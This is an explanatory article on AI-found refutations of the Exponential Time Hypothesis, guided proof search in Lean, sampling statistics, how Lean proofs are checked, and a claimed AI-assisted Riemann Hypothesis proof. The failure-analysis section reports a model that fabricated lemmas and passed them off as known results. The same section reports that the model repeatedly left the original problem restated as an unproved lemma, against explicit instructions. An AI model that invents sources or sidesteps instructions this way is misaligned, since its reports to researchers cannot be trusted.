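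Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that it could not. With n for the number of variables and L for the length of the formula, *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states their Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, as follows:

There exists a constant c > 0 such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn) · L^O(1).

The factor L^O(1) allows any fixed power of the formula's length. A different algorithm for each c would be enough to refute ETH. A single algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n would also refute it, and would be a stronger result.

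A proof of ETH would also prove P ≠ NP, so it is unlikely to be easy. In 2025 *Frontiers of Computer Science* published a claimed proof of a stronger statement, that SAT takes at least 2^(δn) time for every δ below 1. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. Any such proof is difficult because it has to cover methods that nobody has thought of yet.

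### The disproofs of October 2026

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found a proof that ETH is false. OpenAI's paper is *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* and Anthropic's is *A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT*. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time that both claim as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

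The exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows without limit, so it eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. Both algorithms also solve a more general problem than the one ETH covers. They count the satisfying assignments instead of only deciding whether one exists, and they work for clauses of any fixed maximum length.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods. If 100 variables fell into two groups of 50 with no clause linking them, a program could count the solutions for each group and multiply, trying 2 × 2^50 assignments instead of 2^100. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the algorithm introduces a number T that changes which variables some of the clauses contain. At T = 0 the formula is the original one. At certain other values of T it nearly splits into small groups, which makes counting much faster.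 The total is a polynomial in T, so a program with enough information about the polynomial at those values can calculate the total at T = 0.

The example has two clauses, "A or B" and "B or C", which five of the eight assignments satisfy. Treat true as 1 and false as 0, and replace B in the second clause with (1 − T)B + TC. The count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only C, so the clauses share no variables and can be counted separately. "A or B" has three solutions and "C" has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. The line's slope is −2, so going back from T = 1 to T = 0 adds 2 and gives the correct count, 5.

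In this example the slope takes the most computation, because it depends on how the total changes just away from T = 1, where the formula doesn't split. Large formulas also never split completely. The groups still share a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true, and the program has to go through every combination of these. According to Dias and Lima, most of the ingenuity in the proof goes into keeping the computation for all these steps small at once.

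OpenAI proves its best bound in an appendix by a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network. Anthropic's algorithm also uses tables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes it as a recursion in which each level squares the number of tables, doubling the logarithm of that number, and lowers the exponent by a constant factor. The paper achieves a factor of 1/√2 per level, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that logarithm. This produces the √log n in the running time.

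### No practical speed-up

The divisor √log n / log log n grows extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and no hidden constant, it reaches 2 when n is 2^256, or about 10^77 variables. The size at which OpenAI's general bound beats trying every assignment depends heavily on the hidden constant. Dias and Lima calculate that it is about 10^32 variables if the constant is 2, and 10^126 if it is 3. They then traced the actual constants through the appendix and found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement only when the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

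Majdoddin compared Anthropic's algorithm with the best existing ones instead of with exhaustive search. For counting solutions when there are as many clauses as variables, he lowered the break-even point from 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420. For 3-SAT in general, his best estimate is still 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also argues that no algorithm built on the same plan can gain anything for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, however well someone tunes it. His paper is a single-author preprint written with the help of Claude models, but he reaches the same main conclusion as Dias and Lima, that the algorithms are of no use on any formula a computer could store. He notes that both companies state plainly in their papers that the algorithms are not meant to be run.

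### How far people have verified the disproofs

Both companies published Lean versions of their proofs. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, but that bound still refutes ETH. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, report that the Lean statement for Anthropic's proof covers exact counting and specifies the kind of machine that does it. The machine matters because a formal claim about running time is meaningless unless it defines what counts as a step. People still have to check what the formal statement says, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

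Impagliazzo, Paturi and MIT's Ryan Williams are organising an independent review. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* carries an AFP interview in which Williams, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, said he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the three asked OpenAI for all its raw data, which it agreed to publish, and warned that their involvement was not a certification. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI's own mathematical advisers had recommended that companies not give selected people early access to results, partly because it lets companies benefit from the reviewers' reputations.

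The review had not reached a verdict by 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). On the day of the announcements, Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof, which gives a separate algorithm for each c. Kintali's version follows OpenAI's argument, so it is not independent evidence. On 28 November, Cook reported another, simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Brunner and colleagues, specialists in this kind of hardness result, write simply that ETH is false. Two separate machine-checked proofs make it very unlikely that ETH is true, and the remaining risk is mostly that the formal statements don't express the intended claims.

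### What changes if ETH is false

P versus NP is still open, because the new running time grows far faster than any polynomial. Haken's bound and the results of Statman and Orevkov are unaffected, since they don't depend on how fast SAT can be solved. Atserias and Müller's theorem is also unaffected, since it assumes only that P ≠ NP.

The results at risk are those that assume ETH to show that some other problem is hard. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers rely on ETH, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, which cites *WIRED*.

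Brunner and colleagues think the damage is much smaller. They propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Under this hypothesis, for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) time. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because dividing the exponent by something like √log n lowers it less than reducing its power by any constant ε would. Brunner and colleagues prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with the number of variables in place of L.

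Most of the old results then still hold, with slightly smaller exponents. One example is the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. ETH ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of points. The older hypothesis rules out exponents of n^0.99 or n^0.999. For a million points, n^0.99 is about 871,000.

Results that depended on a logarithmic factor no longer follow when the Satisfiability Hypothesis replaces ETH. In one such problem, some pairs of points in a k-by-k grid are linked, and the task is to choose one point from each row so that every two chosen points are linked. ETH implies that the exponent in the running time must grow like k log k, which is roughly the exponent for trying every choice. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out only an exponent of k^(1−ε), so researchers would need a separate assumption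 to recover the k log k bound.

For clauses of unlimited length, near-exhaustive search may still be the best possible method. Brunner and colleagues note that it remains open whether an algorithm can solve SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n), multiplied by a power of the number of clauses, for some ε > 0. The new methods gain less over exhaustive search as clauses get longer. In the bound that Wu and Wang quote from Anthropic, the exponent contains the square of the maximum clause length, so even clauses whose length grows very slowly with n can eliminate the gain.

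The faster algorithms also lead to new lower bounds on circuit size, through a connection Williams developed between fast counting and circuits. Wu and Wang credit OpenAI with showing that circuits with m inputs can't always solve a certain problem with fewer than about m√log m gates, and they extend the result to other kinds of gate. This is a long way from settling Gödel's question, because the problem lies in a class thought to be much harder than NP, and proving P ≠ NP through circuits would require a bound larger than every power of m.

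### Whether the speed-up carries over to proof search

Gödel's question translates into SAT, so a faster SAT algorithm could give a faster way of finding proofs, depending on how many variables the translation adds.

*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) shows that if ETH is false, many network problems have faster algorithms, including the one about touching every link. But according to the paper, no such gain is known when the chosen points must also be connected to each other. The natural way to express this connection in a formula is to record, for each chosen point, a neighbour that leads back to a common starting point. Identifying one of n points takes about log n bits, so the formula has about n log n variables, too many to preserve the improvement.

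Proofs have the same problem. Suppose that a proof is n bits long. Exhaustive search tries 2^n strings and runs the checker on each. To use the new algorithms, we have to write the checker's work into the formula as well. A line that follows by modus ponens depends on two earlier lines, which could be anywhere in the proof, and the checker has to look them up. Standard ways of turning a program into a formula need about t log t variables for a program that runs for t steps. Even if the checker needs only about n steps, the formula has

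N ≈ n log n

variables, and a similar number of clauses. When the number of clauses is in proportion to the number of variables, the algorithms have a slightly better running time of 2^O(N/√log N). Substituting for N gives an exponent of about

n log n / √log n = n√log n

which is *larger* than n. For the speed-up to survive, the translation would have to multiply the number of variables by something that grows more slowly than √log n.

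For a proof of about a million bits (2^20), with the hidden constant set to 1, the formula has about 21 million variables. The new algorithms' exponent is then about 4.3 million, compared with about one million for exhaustive search. Exhaustive search has the smaller exponent because it guesses only the bits of the proof, and running the checker determines the other variables. The new algorithms' guaranteed running time depends on the total number of variables, including those the proof bits determine.

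So the disproofs of ETH, as they stand, don't give a faster way to answer Gödel's question. A more economical translation might change that, but the gain would still be tiny compared with what Gödel had in mind. Even with no overhead and a constant of 1, finding a million-bit proof would take about 2^224,000 steps.

### Hard cases and interesting theorems

All these hardness results concern the worst inputs of each length. P ≠ NP does not rule out a program that quickly proves every theorem anyone will ever care about and fails only on formulas designed to defeat it. In 1995, Impagliazzo used the name "Heuristica" for a possible world in which NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, so hard examples are difficult to find.

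The Pythagorean triples problem is one example. It had far too many variables for any worst-case guarantee to be useful, but a solver finished it because the clauses constrained each other tightly. Prover9's quick work on the magma laws is another.

Hard cases also arise outside contrived formulas. Banks and browsers rely on encryption that would fail if certain NP problems were easy on typical inputs. If someone multiplies two random 300-digit primes and publishes the result, the statement that this number has a factor between 1 and itself takes a few lines, and so does its proof, which consists of the two primes. A fast test shows that the number is composite, but no known method for ordinary computers can find the primes in a reasonable time. Few people would want such facts about particular numbers as theorems, but they show that a short statement with a short proof can be out of reach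 even when no one has looked for a worst case.

The success of provers on known theorems is also weaker evidence than it looks. Mathematicians know those theorems because somebody managed to prove them, so they exclude statements with short proofs that nobody has found. It is hard to say how many open problems have such proofs, and complexity theory can't be used to estimate the number, because its theorems concern infinite families of statements rather than individual ones.

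The way ETH was disproved supports the optimists. OpenAI's argument is about sixty pages long, or well over 100,000 characters. With 30 possible characters at each position, there are more than 10^147,000 texts of that length. Two companies say that their models found a proof on the same day, 16 October, without any general method for finding proofs quickly. The models searched only a tiny, well-chosen part of the possibilities.

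## Searching for proofs with a trained model

Provers like Prover9 choose their next inference by rules that a programmer wrote. In newer guided search, a trained model chooses it. The search usually works backwards from the theorem, as the Logic Theorist did, reducing it to easier goals until none are left to prove.

### One search, step by step

An unfinished Lean proof has a state, which consists of the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. At the start, the facts are that a and b are even, and the goal is that a + b is even. Each move, which Lean users call a tactic, changes the state. A proof can go like this:

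1. Unpack the word "even". There is some k with a = k + k, and some m with b = m + m.
2. Propose k + m as the number whose double is a + b. The goal becomes a + b = (k + m) + (k + m).
3. Run a tactic that does routine algebra. It closes the goal, and the proof is complete.

At step 2, a prover could propose any expression in place of k + m, so it has infinitely many possible moves. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) gives this as one of two reasons why the methods that had mastered Go did not carry over directly to proofs. OpenAI's prover used a language model to propose moves, because a language model can write new expressions. It solved 41.2% of miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, up from a previous best of 29.3%.

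The program asks the model for several moves and has Lean try each one. Suppose the proposals at step 2 are x, k and k + m. Lean rejects x because nothing in the state is called x. It accepts k, but the goal is then a + b = k + k, which is false unless b is zero. No later move can prove that, so the program has to go back to the earlier state and try k + m. Lean catches illegal moves immediately, but the program can waste a lot of searching after a legal move that leads to a dead end.

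*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small open prover that discards any move leading back to a goal already on the path. In one run, this removed 18% of the otherwise valid moves. The model also proposed duplicate moves, which left fewer different moves to try at 32% of the states. Forcing more variety in how the moves began raised the success rate by 2.0 percentage points when the search budget was small.

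### What ranking saves

Suppose a proof has ten steps, with 50 possible moves at each step. There are then 50^10, or about 10^17, paths to try. If a model ranks the moves and the program keeps only the best three at each step, 3^10 = 59,049 paths remain, few enough for a computer to try them all.

This only works if the right move is always among the three. If it is there 95% of the time at each step, independently, the whole proof survives with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. Keeping five moves instead of three might raise the 95% to 99% and the 60% to 90%, but it leaves 9.8 million paths, 165 times as many. (Most theorems have more than one proof, so the real odds are better than this.)

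Splitting goals can reduce the search even more. If the first move turns the theorem into two separate goals that need five steps each, the program can search for the two proofs independently, which takes 2 × 3^5 = 486 paths. Searching every combination of the two would again take 59,049.

Ranking reduces the computation needed at each step, but the number of possible paths still grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With three moves to try per step, a search for a 100-step proof has about 5 × 10^47 paths.

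### AlphaProof and tree search

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, is the best-known prover that searches step by step. According to Chen and Jiang, its neural network produces two outputs for each state. One is a probability for each possible move, and the other estimates how many steps remain. The program builds a tree of states by repeating a cycle:

1. Starting from the theorem, follow the most promising branch to a state it has not fully explored. "Promising" combines a good estimate with a bonus for branches that the program has rarely visited.
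2. Sample several moves there and run them in Lean. Each legal one adds a new state to the tree.
3. Estimate how far the new states are from a finished proof, and use the estimates to update every state on the way back to the theorem.

The search backtracks without a separate rule, since the next cycle starts down another branch when the estimates along the current one get worse. If a move splits a goal in two, AlphaProof works first on the half that looks harder, because it scores a proof by its longest branch.

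Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of that year's six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score of 28 points was one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for the others, while contestants had nine hours in total.

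During those days, AlphaProof not only searched for proofs but also generated variations of the contest problems, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs it found. Chen and Jiang report that this method can find proofs the general model would miss after days of search. Because the training changes the model, a theorem that AlphaProof can prove only this way was not part of the overhang in the model it started the contest with.

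### Whole proofs and informal proofs

A language model can also write a complete Lean proof in one go. Without feedback, it has to predict the proof state after each step, and an early mistake can invalidate the rest of the proof. Most current systems therefore send Lean's error messages back to the model, which edits the proof and tries again.

Any strong language model can write whole proofs without special training data, which is the main attraction of this design. It also has the best scores on miniF2F. Kripner and Straka's NanoProof, a tree searcher, solves 50.8% with 16 attempts per problem. They quote 88.1% with 32 attempts for Goedel-Prover-V2 and 99.6% for Seed-Prover, both of which write whole proofs. But unlike NanoProof, those systems start from large pretrained models. BFS-Prover-V2, which searches step by step and also starts from a large model, reaches 86.1%, or 95.1% with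 a second model to plan the proof. Most of the gap may therefore be due to model size. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question which design is better for the same amount of computation.

Tree search still has advantages that don't depend on the model's size. The program can restart from any intermediate state, reuse a goal it has already proved, and devote more of its search budget to the part of the proof that needs it.

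Another approach is to do the mathematics in prose, often with many agents working in parallel, and translate only the promising arguments into Lean. Prose can skip routine steps and use concepts that nobody has defined in Lean yet. Chen and Jiang describe Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini, which drafts an argument, looks for errors in it, corrects them and repeats, searching the literature as it goes. But the same model family writes and checks the argument, so a subtle error can survive until somebody formalises the proof or an expert reads it.

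The three approaches combine well. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that reasons informally, turns its ideas into formal lemmas and searches for their proofs in Lean. The system performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. However, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues point out in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (May 2026) that in research mathematics, people had mostly used Lean to confirm results that a person or an AI had first found in prose. Their study was the first large test of searching for new results directly in Lean.

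### The 353 Erdős problems

An online catalogue lists more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. By early February 2026, volunteers had written 353 of them in Lean, and the group at Google DeepMind tried all 353.

Each attempt starts from a file with the problem's statement and the word "sorry" where the proof should be. "Sorry" is Lean's placeholder, which closes any goal without proof. A file that compiles but still contains the placeholder is a proof sketch, and the agent's job is to get rid of every "sorry". The researchers built four agents:

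| Agent | Can call AlphaProof | Shares sketches between workers |
|---|---|---|
| A (basic) | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D (full) | Yes | Yes |

In agent A, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately. Each copy edits the file, gets Lean's error messages and edits again. If gaps remain when a session ends, the model writes what it has learned into the file as a comment, and the next session starts from there.

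Agents C and D keep a common pool of sketches. Lean can say only whether a proof is complete, so a cheaper model compares the unfinished sketches, seven at a time, and the results give each sketch a rating like a chess player's. The program then scores the 64 best sketches to choose the next one to work on:

score = q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1)

Here q is the sketch's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is the number of times the program has already chosen it, and V is the total number of choices so far. Suppose V is 100. A sketch with a rating of 0.9 that the program has chosen 30 times scores about 0.96, while one with a rating of 0.5 that it has chosen once scores 1.5. The program therefore picks the lower-rated sketch. Once it has chosen that sketch three more times, the sketch's score falls to about 0.91, below that of the higher-rated one.

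The researchers ran agent D on all 353 problems, stopping after 3,000 sessions if it had found nothing. It solved nine, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Experts then confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original questions.

Problem 125, one of the nine, shows how the parts of agent D work together. It concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question, open since 1996, was whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N for every large enough N. The answer is no. In a session that the paper reproduces, Gemini wrote a sketch with four gaps, and AlphaProof filled three of them in ten minutes. Gemini classed the fourth as too big and broke it into smaller lemmas. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

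Another solved problem, from 1970, was to find an infinite set in which no member a divides the sum of two larger members b and c, but which still has at least k√N members up to every large N, for some fixed k > 0. The agent built the set from widely spaced blocks of numbers. Each block has its own odd prime, which divides every number in the block, and every number in a later block leaves remainder 1 when divided by that prime. If b or c is in a later block than a, then b + c leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by the prime for a's block, so a cannot divide it. If all three are in the same block, a still cannot divide b + c, because b and c are both larger than a and the block is narrow enough that their sum is more than 2a but at most 2.2a.

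The published write-up rules out b + c = 2a by choosing numbers of which no three are evenly spaced. That step is unnecessary because b and c are both larger than a, so their sum is always more than 2a. A search stops at the first proof it finds, which may not be the tidiest. Kripner and Straka's program could shorten 59% of NanoProof's multi-step proofs.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested the agent on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). It proved 44 of them (about 9%), counting only those that a manual review found to be correctly stated and previously unproved. This rate is not comparable with the one for the Erdős problems, because the two sets were chosen differently. Gemini picked the OEIS conjectures from a list of 2,649, partly because they looked suitable for automatic proof, whereas the researchers included every Erdős problem that volunteers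 had formalised.

Mathematicians also gave the agent harder problems from their own fields. It solved two of four open problems in algebraic geometry, one of which had been open for about 15 years. In optimisation, the researchers let it change an algorithm's step sizes while it looked for a proof that the algorithm converges quickly. It found step sizes that nobody had tried and proved that they give a better guarantee.

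### When the simple agent was enough

Afterwards, the researchers ran the other agents on the nine Erdős problems that agent D had solved. To their surprise, agent A solved all nine. On most of them, agent D cost about twice as much as agent A. But agent D was two to five times cheaper on numbers 125 and 138, which were among the hardest. Agent B, which adds only AlphaProof, was about as good as agent A on most problems and more efficient on two.

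Sharing sketches alone did not help either. Agent D did worse than the basic agent when it had a single worker. With three or six workers, it was more efficient than with the usual ten on easy problems but no better on the hardest.

The comparison is limited because agent D had already solved all nine problems. Agent A might solve some of the 344 that D failed on, so its score on the full list is unknown.

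The choice of language model mattered much more. The researchers repeated the basic agent's runs with two smaller Gemini models, making 100 attempts at each of the nine problems, and neither model solved any. A model that succeeded on one attempt in 300 on average would have had about a 95% chance of at least one success in 900 attempts. AlphaProof also failed on all nine when it searched alone. So Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs are poor evidence of overhang in the smaller models, even though all of these models had access to the same axioms and Lean library. They are better evidence of overhang in Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, since it needed only a simple loop to produce them.

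The figure of a few hundred dollars per problem also leaves out the cost of finding out which problems were solvable. At a hypothetical $300 per attempt, the 353 attempts would cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine solutions. Failed attempts probably cost more than successful ones, because they ran until the limit.

### Repeated attempts

Agent A's 100 attempts per problem are an example of repeated sampling. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

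1 − (1 − p)^n

| Attempts | p = 1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 63% |

A model that almost always fails can still be a useful prover if there is a way to recognise its rare successes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that more sampling does not improve the final answer if the system can't tell which candidate is correct. Lean removes this problem for formal proofs by checking whether each candidate is valid.

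The formula overestimates how many problems a model will solve when people apply it to a whole set of problems using the average success rate. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on half of the problems and 0.01% of the time on the other half. The average is about 10%, so the formula predicts that 32 attempts per problem will solve 97% of the problems. Those attempts would actually solve almost all of the easy half and almost none of the hard half, or about 50% in total. Increasing to 128 attempts adds only about half a percentage point.

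*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes this as correlation. A tester who doesn't know how hard a problem is learns something from each failure, namely that the problem is probably one of the hard ones. In the example, the chance of success is 10% on the first attempt, but after 32 failures it is below 0.03% on the next. The paper measures how closely attempts at the same problem go together with a number ρ between 0 and 1. For the purpose of estimating a model's success rate, n attempts at one problem are then worth only

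n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 100 attempts are worth about nine, and no number of attempts is worth more than ten.

The success rates of real provers flatten in the same way. In *EconProver* (2025), going from 8 to 32 attempts per theorem raised the success rate by 6.1%, while going from 32 to 128 raised it by only 0.6% for four times the computation. Success closely followed how varied the openings of the proofs were, which suggests that many of the extra attempts repeated earlier ones. In the Erdős study, agents that worked independently also gained less and less from each additional attempt.

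More varied attempts help provers find proofs. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) gave provers two, four or eight rewritten versions of each statement, all with the same mathematical content, and the provers solved more theorems each time the number of versions went up.

The other way to use inference compute is to let each attempt run longer. *EconProver* found that long written reasoning mainly helps with difficult theorems, while the model can often prove easy ones directly. But *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) cites work in which continued reasoning stopped helping or made results worse, and other work in which the best balance between longer attempts and more attempts depended on the problem's difficulty.

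Spreading attempts across many problems first usually yields the most new theorems. With 10,000 attempts and problems like those in the two-part example, making 100 attempts at each of 100 problems would solve about 50, while making ten attempts at each of 1,000 would solve about 447.

Flat returns do not prove that a model has nothing left to find. Testers who have made n attempts, with c successes, usually estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

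1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) uses this formula for repeated independent attempts at formal proofs. With two successes in 16 attempts, the estimated chance for four attempts is 45%. With no successes, the estimate is zero for every k, however small or large the true probability is. A model that succeeds 3% of the time fails 100 times in a row about once in 20 cases. On hard problems the probability may be far lower than that, which is why *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses how uncertain such estimates are. One hundred failures therefore say little about what 100,000 attempts would find.

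### How the search fails

Lean does not measure how close an incomplete proof is to completion, so a proof with one gap counts as unproved whether the gap is trivial or contains the whole problem. AlphaProof's estimates of the remaining distance and the ratings in agents C and D are meant to supply that measure, but both are guesses by a trained model. If the model misjudges an unfamiliar kind of argument, the search will abandon the right branch early.

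Missing lemmas and definitions cause another kind of failure. Lean's main library covers number theory and combinatorics well, and Tsoukalas and colleagues had most of their successes in those areas and in convex optimisation. The AlphaProof team used a separate system for the Olympiad's geometry problems, partly because the library had too little geometry of that kind. An agent can add its own definitions, but a problem that needs a whole new theory may require hundreds of them before the first useful theorem. In several of the failed Erdős attempts, the best sketches relied on lemmas that the model described as known results from the literature, but the researchers found that it had made them up.

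Long proofs are the hardest to find, though good lemmas can make the search much smaller. If a program keeps three moves per step, splitting a 100-step proof into ten lemmas of ten steps each reduces the number of paths it has to search from about 5 × 10^47 to about 590,000. But the program first needs the right ten lemmas, and badly chosen ones don't help. In the failed attempts that Tsoukalas and colleagues examined, agent D often proved the routine parts of a theorem and left one lemma unproved, which was the original problem in slightly different words. The model kept doing this even though they had explicitly told it not to.

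## Checking the proofs and picking out the theorems that matter

A proof file with no gaps can be more misleading than one with an unproved lemma. The unproved lemma is marked with "sorry", but a file with no gaps may prove something other than what it appears to prove.

### What the kernel checks

In Lean, a proof is an object that the computer stores, and a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose the boiler's owner has a proof p that the pump has lost power, and f and g are proofs of the two "if" premises. Then f(p) is a proof that the tank is not filling, and g(f(p)) is a proof that the boiler will run dry. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, confirms that each function in g(f(p)) receives a proof of the right statement. It rejects f(g(p)), because g takes a proof that the tank is not filling, and p is a proof that the pump has lost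 power.

People and AI models mostly write tactics, which build these expressions. A tactic can be a large program with bugs, but the kernel checks whatever it builds, so a bug normally leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), notes in *Lean* that Lean can also export a finished proof for other programs to check.

The kernel does not check whether the pump has really lost power, whether the formal statement means what its name suggests, whether an accompanying paper gives the same argument, or whether anybody wants the theorem.

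### Four checks before believing a Lean proof

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists what a person claiming a proof has to show. First, the code must compile on other people's computers. Lean changes every month, so the proof has to be part of a project that specifies the exact versions of Lean and its libraries. The project must also build the file that contains the main theorem. Otherwise the build can finish without errors because Lean never checked the proof.

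The second check is for extra axioms. Anyone can add an axiom to Lean, including a false one, so the check uses a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Only three are allowed. Roughly, these are that two statements that imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that equivalent objects become equal when grouped by that equivalence. Any use of "sorry" in the proof also shows up on the list.

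The third check is whether the formal statement means what its author intended, and only people can make the final judgement. A user can define and name the statement "2 + 2 = 5" without proving it, and a careless reader may take it for a theorem. A user can also call any complicated formula "TheRiemannHypothesis", or redefine the whole numbers so that a trivial statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

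Honest mistakes are probably more common. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. A formal version that omits "positive" is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A version with an added assumption that nothing satisfies is true but worthless. Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a textbook formula. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers.

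A wrongly stated lemma inside a proof does less harm than a wrongly stated final theorem. In an example from the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, an AI tool formalised a lemma incorrectly, which made it suspiciously easy to prove. A person might have noticed, but the tool did not. The contributor who describes the case points out that the error would have surfaced when another proof tried to use the lemma, provided the final theorem was stated correctly. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on the final statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is.

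Finally, the kernel may have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean has had bugs, but people have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages. A mistake in one version is unlikely to be in the others, so a proof that passes several is much safer.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is closely connected to how the primes are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all of its zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library instead of a conventional paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the library's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line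 per second without a break would take about 200 days.

The Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematical library) declared full confidence in the proof the next day. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces their joint statement, which goes through the checks:

- *The statement.* Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement the year before, so nobody had worded it to suit this proof.
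- *Compilation.* Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and got the same exported proof.
- *The match between them.* Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a file of its own. Two independent comparison programs confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.
- *The proof.* Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted the export. Lean source files can run code of their own while they compile, so a malicious file might interfere with a check. The export is inert.

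Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. These proofs assume set theory, and some assumption is unavoidable because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published records of his checks. According to HeadTopics, the checker con-leche accepted the proof in about 3 minutes 15 seconds, and another, nanoda, took about 28 minutes. A third, lean4lean, first stopped on five files that exceeded a computation limit, but accepted them once the limit was raised. Sutherland also tested whether the proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which guards against a flaw in how the hypothesis was worded. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems use only the three standard axioms. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann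 hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

The library also proves a generalised hypothesis, though only for the family known as Dirichlet L-functions. Broader versions are still open.

None of this checked a human-readable explanation, because none existed. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he later said that his widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages was a joke. He also conceded that the code was full of "garbage" and thought that much of it might be unnecessary. Unnecessary code makes the proof harder to learn from but no less valid, because Lean checks every lemma equally strictly.

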